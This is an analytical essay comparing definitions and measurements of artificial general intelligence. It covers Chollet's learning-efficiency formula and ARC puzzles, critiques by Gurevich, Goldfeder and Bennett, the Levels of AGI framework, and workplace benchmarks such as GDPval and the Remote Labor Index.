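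Engineers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge or by collecting more data. Chollet imagines a large table that pairs situations in a video game with good actions. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar entry and takes the action listed there. With unlimited training data, this method could master any video game, but only because the table would have an entry close to almost everything that could happen. The program would be no better at handling a situation unlike any in the table.

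His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, probably using abilities that would help with many other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet thinks this explains why people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. They had wrongly assumed that the machine would need the same general abilities as a person.

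This argument shows that skill can be misleading, but not that testers should ignore it. Developers can't easily use priors and data to produce skill at tasks that nobody anticipated. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Success on a broad set of such tasks would be strong evidence of intelligence under his definition too.

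### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, what it experienced while learning, and how much the tasks required it to generalise.

In the formal version, the system receives situations and feedback during a training phase, then produces a "skill program". This program handles new situations in an evaluation phase without further help from the system. Chollet attributes intelligence to the system and only skill to the program.

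The formula for reaching a sufficient level of skill is:

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ], summed over successful curricula C

| Symbol | Meaning | How Chollet defines it |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The skill level that counts as solving the task | The evaluator chooses it |
| ω | The value of solving the task | The evaluator chooses it |
| C and p(C) | A curriculum and its probability | A curriculum is the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training |
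| GD | Generalisation difficulty | K(S given R and A) / K(S) |
| P | Priors | (K(S) − K(S given A)) / K(S) |
| E | Experience | The sum over training steps of K(S given the system so far) − K(S given the system so far and the new data), divided by K(S) |

S is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation. R is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and A is the system before training. K(S given A) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when it has A to work from. (Chollet writes H for this quantity instead of K.)

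A system's **scope** is the set of tasks that the evaluator values and that the system can learn to the required level. For human-like intelligence, the evaluator would give a high value to tasks that people care about and zero to tasks irrelevant to human life.

**Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training data. Chollet describes it in words as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which makes more sense as a measure of difficulty.

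He illustrates generalisation with points on a line. In training, the system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fit both points is that positive numbers are "true". The system is then tested on −0.1, which is also "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one classifies −0.1 correctly.

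Chollet concludes that being prepared for the future requires a longer program. This conflicts somewhat with Solomonoff's preference for short programs, although one example can't show which approach works better in general. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

**Priors and experience** cover only information relevant to the task, so knowing a lot about chess hardly raises a system's priors for plumbing. Experience measures how much each new piece of data could have taught an ideal learner who knew what the system knew at that point. Information the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

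**Curriculum.** The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit. Better teaching can raise a system's score by reducing the experience it needs to reach the same level.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, systems A and B both always reach a skill of 0.8 on a single task. The task has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.3 for both systems.

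| | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.24 |
| System B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 × 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.08 |

A used a third of the priors and experience that B did, so it scores three times as high, although the two would tie on a test of skill. B's experience is greater than 1 because B had to see much of the same information repeatedly. In practice, B's larger priors would probably also reduce its generalisation difficulty and widen the gap.

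If a system already contains the whole solution to a task, the generalisation difficulty is zero and so is the system's score. The thousand-trade system would therefore score zero on every trade. A qualified plumber would also score zero on plumbing if testing began only after she had qualified, though she might have scored very well as an apprentice.

### Where the formula loses precision

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that Chollet's ratios depend heavily on the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose the generalisation-difficulty fraction for a task is 1 bit over 100 bits, or 0.01. If every program needed an extra million bits in another language, the fraction would become 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1. The same task would go from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest.

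Nobody would choose such a wasteful language, and Gurevich accepts that people could agree on a carefully chosen one. But they still couldn't compute the quantities, and he points out that no algorithm can even estimate K to within a fixed margin of error. He thinks the mathematics is best taken as inspiration, and that the basic idea of efficient learning doesn't depend on it.

With large language models, testers also have to decide when learning began. If they treat the training algorithm as the system, it starts with very little knowledge, and its experience includes much of the internet. Chollet does this in his example of a game-playing neural network, where the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is its skill program. But a finished language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so testers could instead treat the finished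 model as the system. It would then have very little experience and enormous priors.

Testers cannot look up the quantities that either approach requires. For the first, they would need to know how much of the training text was relevant to the task and new to the system at that point in training. For the second, they would need to know how much of the solution was already in the model. The same uncertainty arises with people, since testers could start counting a person's experience at birth or on the day of the test.

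Chollet acknowledges that fully quantifying priors would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that all of them can learn, and at a fixed level of skill. The most intelligent system is then the one that needs the least experience.

Chollet takes the shared priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The theory holds that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry. Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), rely on these assumptions and avoid language and other acquired knowledge.

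This procedure is much more precise than the formula, but it applies to fewer systems. A system with no built-in sense of space starts at a disadvantage. Chollet also says people should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors, which arguably excludes any model trained on much of the internet.

Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, raised a more basic objection when Gurevich asked him about the definition. He agreed that Chollet had a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to. This is close to Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness. A score for learning efficiency would be more convincing if it predicted, for example, how quickly people or machines learn unfamiliar jobs.

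### Are people general?

Chollet's formula works in principle with any scope of tasks. For example, it could compare octopuses on tasks that matter to octopuses. But Chollet thinks human tasks are the only scope people can meaningfully assess at present, and he rejects the idea of measuring every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale.

One of his reasons is that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few dots, probably because the task resembles navigation. When researchers asked people for the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. People also find shape-fitting puzzles much harder in three dimensions than in two, and are effectively unable to do them in four.

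Goldfeder and colleagues go further and claim that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". They consider two arguments for calling it general: an educated adult can do many different things, and people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They think both are circular because the standard for generality is drawn from human activities, so humans are bound to meet it. Evolution may also distort our sense of what is difficult. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but chess has proved much easier for computers.

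Hassabis objected, with Musk's endorsement, that brains could learn anything computable. Whether this makes them general depends largely on how much time and memory they are allowed. With unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out a chess engine's calculations by hand and beat Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best player in history. But at one position a minute, day and night, the person would need almost two years to examine the first million positions, which a modern engine can do in about a second.

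Hassabis may well be right about what a brain could do without limits. But a laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, including one that learns, and few people would call the laptop generally intelligent for that reason. Wang, Xu and Chollet all treat limits on knowledge, resources or experience as part of why intelligence is needed. If they are right, human limits are relevant, and Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger case.

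Even so, "not general in any meaningful way" is an exaggeration. Evolution did not prepare people for linear algebra or the piano, yet many people learn both. Chollet also considers humans specialised, but he thinks this ability to go far beyond the tasks that shaped our evolution is remarkable and worth understanding. He agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues on most of the facts, and they mainly disagree about whether "general" is a good word for a wide but limited range. A definition can avoid this dispute by stating the range it covers.

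### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They consider Chollet's definition the most similar to theirs, but they don't want human performance to be the main standard for progress.

Goldfeder and colleagues reach SAI partly by testing other definitions for feasibility, consistency and assessability. They argue that Chollet's and Hassabis's definitions fail on consistency because both use the word "general" for a range of human tasks, and that OpenAI's fails on assessability because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. The consistency objection is mostly about labels, since Chollet's formula would work equally well under another name. They respond that the name of a field's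 main goal matters, because calling humans general encourages researchers to imitate humans instead of aiming for something better.

SAI has some trouble with the same tests. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use against Legg and Hutter, is about learning algorithms, so it applies to systems that learn tasks as well as to systems that already do them. SAI avoids the theorem by covering fewer tasks, but "any task humans can do" is still a very wide range, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves argue that specialists will outperform generalists. Voss made a similar point in 2002, when he wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if it had also had to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

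They resolve this by expecting many specialised systems or modules, and suggest that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But then it is unclear what would count as an SAI, since neither system can learn the other's task well. The term might have to apply to the whole collection of systems, or to the process that creates new specialists, which could include a team of human engineers.

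SAI is also hard to assess because "useful" is as open to interpretation as "important". The ambiguity matters mostly for tasks outside the human range, where there are no occupations or exams to use as a guide.

### Speed on what, and from where?

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, definitions that focus on learning have a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while definitions that focus on performance require testing a system on everything.

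However, testers have to choose tasks to measure how quickly a system learns. A system might learn office work quickly and carpentry slowly, so its average speed depends on how many tasks of each kind the testers include. Testers also need a constant supply of new tasks, because developers can prepare a system for any task they have already seen. Definitions based on adaptation therefore need a long list of tasks, as definitions based on performance do. Testers can save work by using a sample of tasks to measure either one.

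Learning speed also depends on what the learner already knows. Someone who speaks Spanish will usually learn Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only Mandarin, but this doesn't make the Spanish speaker more intelligent. Similarly, engineers can make a system learn faster by building in priors, just as they can make it more skilled. Chollet's formula is meant to correct for this advantage, but the metric Goldfeder and colleagues propose does not correct for it. They may not mind, since they want AI to acquire generic knowledge in advance so that it can adapt quickly. That is reasonable for someone who needs a useful system, but their "speed of adaptation" is a different quantity from Chollet's "intelligence".

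Testers must also choose a level of skill and a unit of measurement. Suppose two systems learn to recognise a disease in medical scans, with these invented results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans needed for 80% accuracy | 20 | 500 |
| Time needed for 80% accuracy | 5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Scans needed for 95% accuracy | 20,000 | 2,000 |

A learns faster if the testers count scans and accept 80% accuracy, but B learns faster if they measure time or require 95%. For a rare disease with only 30 known cases, A's result at 80% would matter most, whereas a hospital with a large archive would probably prefer B. Chollet notes that testers could also measure energy, computation or the risks a system takes while learning.

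Speed is therefore a precise metric only after someone has specified the tasks, the starting point, the level of skill and the unit. Competence definitions require most of the same choices, but the system's starting point matters less because these definitions don't depend on how it acquired its abilities.

### Judging the system together with its surroundings

Chen reviews six kinds of definition, including those based on adaptation and learning efficiency, and prefers one based on prediction. It defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. The second part addresses the problem of a perfect predictor that never acts. But how much someone benefits also depends on their circumstances. Two people may predict a flood equally well, but the one who owns a car can escape more easily. To compare their intelligence, a tester would have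 to give them the same means of acting.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks it is a mistake to separate intelligence from these circumstances. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and its success depends on the environment, which includes the people who decide whether it has succeeded. Changing the hardware or the environment can make a successful program fail. Bennett calls the idea that software is intelligent by itself "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He argues that Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's both have this flaw.

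He also says that both equate simplicity with generality. This fairly describes Legg and Hutter's approach, but less so Chollet's, since in Chollet's example of points on a line, a simple rule fails to generalise. The criticism that Chollet's measure depends on how one represents programs is stronger, as Gurevich's calculation shows.

Bennett proposes choosing the "weakest" rule that works, meaning the one that rules out the least, rather than the simplest. For example, a cook whose guest is allergic to nuts could follow the rule "serve only plain rice" or the rule "serve anything without nuts". Both work for this guest, but the looser rule is more likely to suit other guests.

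*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) proves a precise version of this idea. Suppose there are ten possible outputs a system has not yet encountered, and an unknown set of them is correct in a wider task. A rule carries over to the wider task if it allows every output in that set. If every set is equally likely, a rule that allows eight of the ten outputs has a 2^8 / 2^10, or one in four, chance of carrying over, while a rule that allows only five has a one in 32 chance.

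The assumption that every set is equally likely is doubtful because, like the no-free-lunch theorem, it gives patternless possibilities as much weight as orderly ones. Choosing the weakest rule has some experimental support, though in a narrow area. Bennett reports that in tests on binary arithmetic, it improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% compared with choosing the simplest rule.

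Bennett considers system A more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and some others. Each task includes the system's body, environment and goals, so it can also limit how many examples or how much energy the system may use. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and decide when to explore and when to use existing knowledge.

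This comparison needs no weights or reference machine, so two judges who knew exactly which tasks each system could complete would always agree. But the comparison leaves most pairs of systems unranked, because each can usually do something the other can't. If tasks have no deadlines, the fast learner is more adaptable than the thousand-trade system, since it can eventually learn all thousand trades and many more. If the tasks include "repair this boiler today", though, the thousand-trade system can do something the fast learner can't, so neither is more adaptable.

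Comparisons with a human scientist have the same problem. A machine might plan better experiments than the scientist in every field and still be unable to do everything the scientist can, such as taste soup. "At least as generally" must therefore mean something looser than completing all the same tasks, and judges would need to agree on which tasks a machine may fail.

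## Definitions by task performance: which tasks, which humans, how well

Bennett compares a machine with a human scientist, which leaves judges to agree on which tasks the machine may fail. Definitions based on competence have this problem with every kind of work, and anyone who writes one must make at least six choices.

A definition based on task performance needs a set of tasks, which could be all paid work, all mental work or a short list. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols.

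The comparison group matters for tasks such as surgery, which most adults can't perform at all. A machine that removed an appendix badly might beat the average adult and still be far worse than the average surgeon. A definition could require adequate work, work as good as a typical person's, or work better than anyone's.

Definitions also differ in how many of the tasks a system must pass. According to *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Marcus asked for at least three of his five, so a machine with no body could skip the cooking task. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a minimum score in every family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, so a system fails if it scores too low in any one family.

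Testers must decide whether developers may train a system on the tasks in the test. A ban on all preparation would be too strict, since a new nurse also has to learn a hospital's internal procedures. Testers must also decide whether to include physical work, such as plumbing, nursing and cooking.

### Four definitions compared

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, proposed an employment test for what he called human-level AI. The test, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, is that such systems should be able to "perform the tasks for which humans get paid". Nilsson hoped to pass it by building systems that people could teach, instead of a separate program for each job.

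The table compares his test with OpenAI's charter, Hassabis's definition and "Competent AGI", a level in a Google DeepMind framework from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023).

| Choice | Nilsson | OpenAI's charter | Hassabis | Competent AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Paid work | Economically valuable work | Cognitive tasks that humans can do | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
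| Comparison group | Presumably people in those jobs | "Humans" | "Humans" | Adults who have the relevant skill |
| Level | Able to do the job | Better than humans | Able to do the task | At least the median |
| Share of tasks | No figure | "Most" | "Pretty much any" | "Most" |
| Training on the tasks | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Allowed, but the system must also be able to learn new skills |
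| Physical work | Included | Not stated | Excluded | Not required |

A definition that doesn't specify the tasks, the humans used for comparison, or the required level of performance leaves a lot of room for disagreement. "Outperform humans" in OpenAI's charter could mean doing better than the average worker. Morris and colleagues read it more strictly and place it near their "Virtuoso" level, which requires a system to match the top 1% of skilled adults. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The charter's wording does not exclude physical work.

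Hassabis's wording is similarly ambiguous. "Humans can do" could mean that at least one person can do a task or that a typical adult can. No individual human meets the first standard, which is far higher than the second. Some people can compose a great symphony and others can prove a new theorem, but hardly anyone can do both.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas and drew six principles from them:

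1. Judge a system by its capabilities and ignore the process behind them. It doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. Require both generality, the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, how well it does them. A model that can attempt any mathematical problem but often gets the answer wrong has too little performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
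4. Judge what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to work. Legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of a job.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, including socially and artistically valuable ones, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint, much as engineers describe levels of driving automation.

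The framework combines six levels of performance with two categories of generality. "Narrow" means a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The framework's examples date from 2023 and 2024.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
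| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None at the time |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None at the time |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None at the time |
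| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None at the time |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 therefore counted as "Emerging AGI", even though they were already competent at short essays and simple coding.

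This comparison group is much more precise than "humans", but almost no one would reach the Competent level if most of the tasks came from professions. A typical lawyer, for example, is worse at accounting than the median accountant and worse at reading X-rays than the median radiologist. Morris and colleagues accept that people are generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly, and they give this as a reason not to require a perfect score. But the lawyer would need a far larger allowance for failed tasks, unless the test consisted mainly of everyday ones.

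"Levels of AGI" doesn't always use its own comparison group. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But the paper defines Expert as the 90th percentile of skilled adults, which here presumably means people who can draw well.

The required share of tasks is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues refer to "most" tasks in their rating rule, and elsewhere they require a system to pass "the majority" of a future benchmark. But they also expect the eventual pass mark to be very high, though probably not 100%. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the first two descriptions but not the third. Morris and colleagues leave the exact figure to later research and do not propose a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues have since added a taxonomy of cognitive abilities.

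Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality because developers cannot optimise a system in advance for every possible use. This adds an adaptation requirement to a definition based on competence, and it seems to rule out the thousand-trade system.

However, they call such abilities "key prerequisites" in their principles, then leave open whether a benchmark should make any task compulsory. Suppose a benchmark had 200 tasks, five of which tested learning, and a pass mark of 90%. The thousand-trade system could fail all five and still score 97.5%. To exclude it, the designers would have to make the learning tasks compulsory.

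### Degrees of breadth

The two columns put very different systems together. AlphaGo plays one board game, while Siri can answer questions, set alarms and send messages, yet both are narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. They want to forecast a system's effects on society, and a highly specialised system is less likely to disrupt many sectors at once. They therefore propose five levels above zero:

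| Level | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Nothing in any domain | |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | |
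| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | |

This scale distinguishes a Go program from a self-driving car, but its upper levels are broad. G.3 includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which only answered messages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a browser. The scale also has no percentiles, so judges must decide for themselves what it means to operate "successfully" in a domain. G.4 again depends on what counts as "most."

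Morris and colleagues could accept much of this criticism, since they define generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be wide or narrow. They could replace their two columns with five and keep their performance levels. Judges would then have more categories to choose from and would probably disagree more often about where each system belongs.

### Most of what?

Suppose an economy has five groups of work, and a system outperforms people in three of them. All the figures here are invented.

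| Group of work | Share of wages | Share of workers | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | 15% | 25% | Yes |
| Customer service | 12% | 22% | Yes |
| Writing and design | 8% | 8% | Yes |
| Health care | 30% | 22% | No |
| Construction and manufacturing | 35% | 23% | No |

The system passes three of the five groups, or 60%. Those groups account for 55% of workers but only 35% of wages. The system therefore outperforms people at most work if work is measured by the number of groups or workers, but not if it is measured by wages.

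The result also depends on how work is grouped and which groups count. If statisticians split health care into medicine, nursing and pharmacy, the system passes three groups out of seven and loses its majority. If judges exclude construction and manufacturing as physical work, the three groups it passes account for 35 of the remaining 65 percentage points of wages, or about 54%, so the system passes even by wages.

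OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable" suggests weighting by wages or some other measure of value. With wage weighting, however, the system could move further from the threshold because employers adopted it. If adoption halved wages in the three groups where it does well, those groups would account for only about 21% of all wages. A judge could avoid this by using the wages of a fixed year.

The rule in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* doesn't need to weight families of tasks, because a system fails if it falls short in any one of them, but someone still has to decide how to divide tasks into families.

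### Measuring valuable work

In October 2025, two groups published tests of AI systems on paid computer work. The best system in one test matched or beat a professional almost half the time, while the best in the other succeeded 2.5% of the time.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. They are the predominantly digital occupations with the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. An occupation counted as predominantly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted for factors such as importance, were digital.

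Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck from a set of files. The published results cover 220 tasks. For each task, other professionals in the same occupation ranked the AI's work against a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, to be as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons.

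The blinding was imperfect, partly because Grok's responses sometimes included its name. Two human graders making the same comparison of finished work on the same task agreed only 71% of the time. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and its page layouts helped raise its win rate by five percentage points, so the measured competence also depends on how much testers help the system.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, most of them on the platform Upwork, and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects they kept include 3D animation, architecture, video and audio work. Trained evaluators compared the AI's work on each project with the human original and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

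| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Official statistics on occupations | Freelance work |
| Human time per task | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 |
| Graders' question | Which work is better? | Would a client accept this in place of the human's work? |
| Do graders know which work is human? | No, in principle | Yes |
| Best first result | 47.6% wins or ties | 2.5% of projects |

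Several of these differences help explain the gap. Current models are better at documents and spreadsheets than at 3D models and animation, and they have more chances to make a ruinous mistake in longer projects. Mazeika and colleagues regard GDPval's tasks as kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web search. They think success on these tasks shows that AI could help workers, but not that it could complete whole projects alone. Graders may also judge the AI's product more harshly when they know which one a human made.

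Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. The higher figure is weak evidence that they could agree on borderline cases, because almost every project failed. Even two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Scores on the index have risen quickly. At launch, the agent Manus scored 2.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.1% and GPT-5 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026, the best score was 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Claude Fable 5 and gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

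Some of the increase may come from a better harness, the software around a model that feeds it a test, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. According to the announcement quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models had stronger harnesses.

Progress on GDPval's tasks is harder to express as a share of human work. The company Artificial Analysis reruns the 220 public tasks and compares models with one another, using Elo ratings as in chess. Its *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reported a rating of 1606 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 led the company's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* with 1890. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the newer model would win about 84% of comparisons with the older one, but the ratings don't show how often either would beat a professional.

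Neither benchmark shows that a system can do "most economically valuable work". GDPval covers only digital occupations and gives the model all the context it needs in advance, whereas workers often have to find out what a client wants. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work and projects that require talking to people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could automate whole professions.

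The headline score of the Remote Labor Index also counts all projects equally, whatever they cost. The median project cost $200, so a system that completed only the cheaper half would score 50% but earn at most $24,000 of the more than $140,000 on offer, or about 17%. Mazeika and colleagues report dollars earned separately, which someone could use to apply a definition based on economic value.

### Does it matter how a system got its skills?

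Competence definitions are especially practical for employers and governments because they concern the work a system can do now. Testers can also apply the same standard to a neural network, a rule-based program and a person without determining how any of them works internally.

A definition can be neutral about mechanism and still favor some values in its choice of tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) places Levels of AGI among accounts that start with "seemingly neutral" goals, such as a common language for comparing models. The requirement in Levels of AGI to test tasks that people value makes this a fair concern. Unpaid care for a relative has great value to a family but earns no wage, so it would count under Levels of AGI but probably not under OpenAI's charter.

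Goldfeder and colleagues object that the list of tasks never ends. Morris and colleagues agree that nobody can write a complete one, and propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Sampling also helps, because a random sample of 400 tasks would be enough to estimate a system's pass rate to within about five percentage points, however long the full list was. But a random sample has to be drawn from a list. Patwardhan and colleagues used the US government's database of occupations, which describes existing work and includes new kinds of work only after someone adds them.

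A more serious objection is that developers could pass by assembling many narrow skills, such as a thousand separate programs and a switch that sends each request to the right one. Kriuk similarly argues that scaling large models produces "broader narrow intelligence", which covers more tasks but still relies on people to adapt it to each new one.

A thousand useful programs would stay useful to an employer for as long as the work stayed the same. If a system could do 95% of all tasks, and new ones replaced 3% of tasks each year, it would fall below a 90% pass mark within two years unless it could learn the new tasks or its engineers kept adding skills.

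Some evidence also suggests that real systems improve at many skills at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. Most progress was broad and continuous, with little sign of abrupt jumps confined to small groups of tasks. One would expect such jumps if developers were adding separate programs to a collection. But the study covered only tasks that a language model could plausibly address. Training on text from many occupations could also improve many skills at once without making the finished model any better at learning.

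Testers can check for that ability without looking inside the system, by choosing a skill it lacks and seeing whether it can learn it. A competence definition that requires this test answers the objection and remains neutral about mechanism. But it must also specify how unfamiliar the skill has to be, how much help the system may have and how long it gets, as adaptation definitions must.

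## Experiments on adaptation to unfamiliar problems

Most tests written for people are too familiar to show whether a machine can learn. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs to take standard IQ tests. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), the programs scored about as well as a person. As with the puzzle-solving program ANALOGY, the credit belongs to the programmers, who knew what kinds of question to expect. A tester can avoid this by generating problems at random, and around 2010 two groups tried to do so by turning universal intelligence into a practical test.

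### Random programs as environments

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness avoided computing Kolmogorov complexity by sampling programs. They built each program one random character at a time, in a language with about ten characters, and stopped when they drew the character that marks the end. Each extra character makes a particular program about ten times rarer, so short programs dominate the sample, much as simple environments dominate the original formula. Each program served as an environment that took the agent's action as input and printed an observation and a reward. An agent's Algorithmic IQ (AIQ) is its average reward across the sample.

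AIQ ranked a handful of agents in roughly the expected order. Random behaviour scored lowest, simple learning algorithms scored higher, and an approximation of AIXI scored highest. To get these results, Legg and Veness had to choose one reference machine, cut off programs that ran too long, and average rewards over a fixed number of turns. They also gave up on testing people, because an agent might play 100,000 turns in one environment, looking at meaningless symbols, and no human volunteer would put up with that.

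Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that people could take too. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The subject starts with simple environments, moves to more complex ones after doing well, and returns to simpler ones after doing badly. According to the anYnt project's web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the long-term aim was to measure apes, people and machines in the same way.

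Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made their measure of complexity computable by counting a program's running time as well as its length. They also accepted only environments in which random behaviour earns zero reward on average and no single mistake ruins the rest of the session. The second condition excludes the traps in Leike and Hutter's proofs, as well as many real-life situations in which mistakes are permanent.

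In an early prototype of a universal intelligence test, subjects moved between cells while one object left rewards behind it and another left penalties. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* compared people with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, and people did not clearly do better. Few people would consider Q-learning as intelligent as a person, so success in the sampled environments probably depended little on the abilities that make people intelligent. That is a problem for the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure.

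### Puzzles that people find easy

Chollet wrote his ARC puzzles by hand and chose ones that people can solve, rather than sampling from all possible programs. The first version of ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1.

In an invented example, the solver sees three pairs of coloured grids. Each input contains several blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. Each output matches its input, except that yellow fills the closed outlines. The solver then gets a fourth input, with outlines of new shapes and sizes, and has to produce the whole output grid.

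The solver has to divide the grid into objects, notice that some have an inside, and reject rules that fit only one or two of the examples, such as "fill the largest outline". Core Knowledge is enough for all of this. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. Official scores come from hidden puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has to reach companies' models over the internet, so it tests them on a "semi-private" set and keeps a more closely guarded set for its competitions.

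According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. For years, larger language models did little to improve scores. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model updates its weights on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

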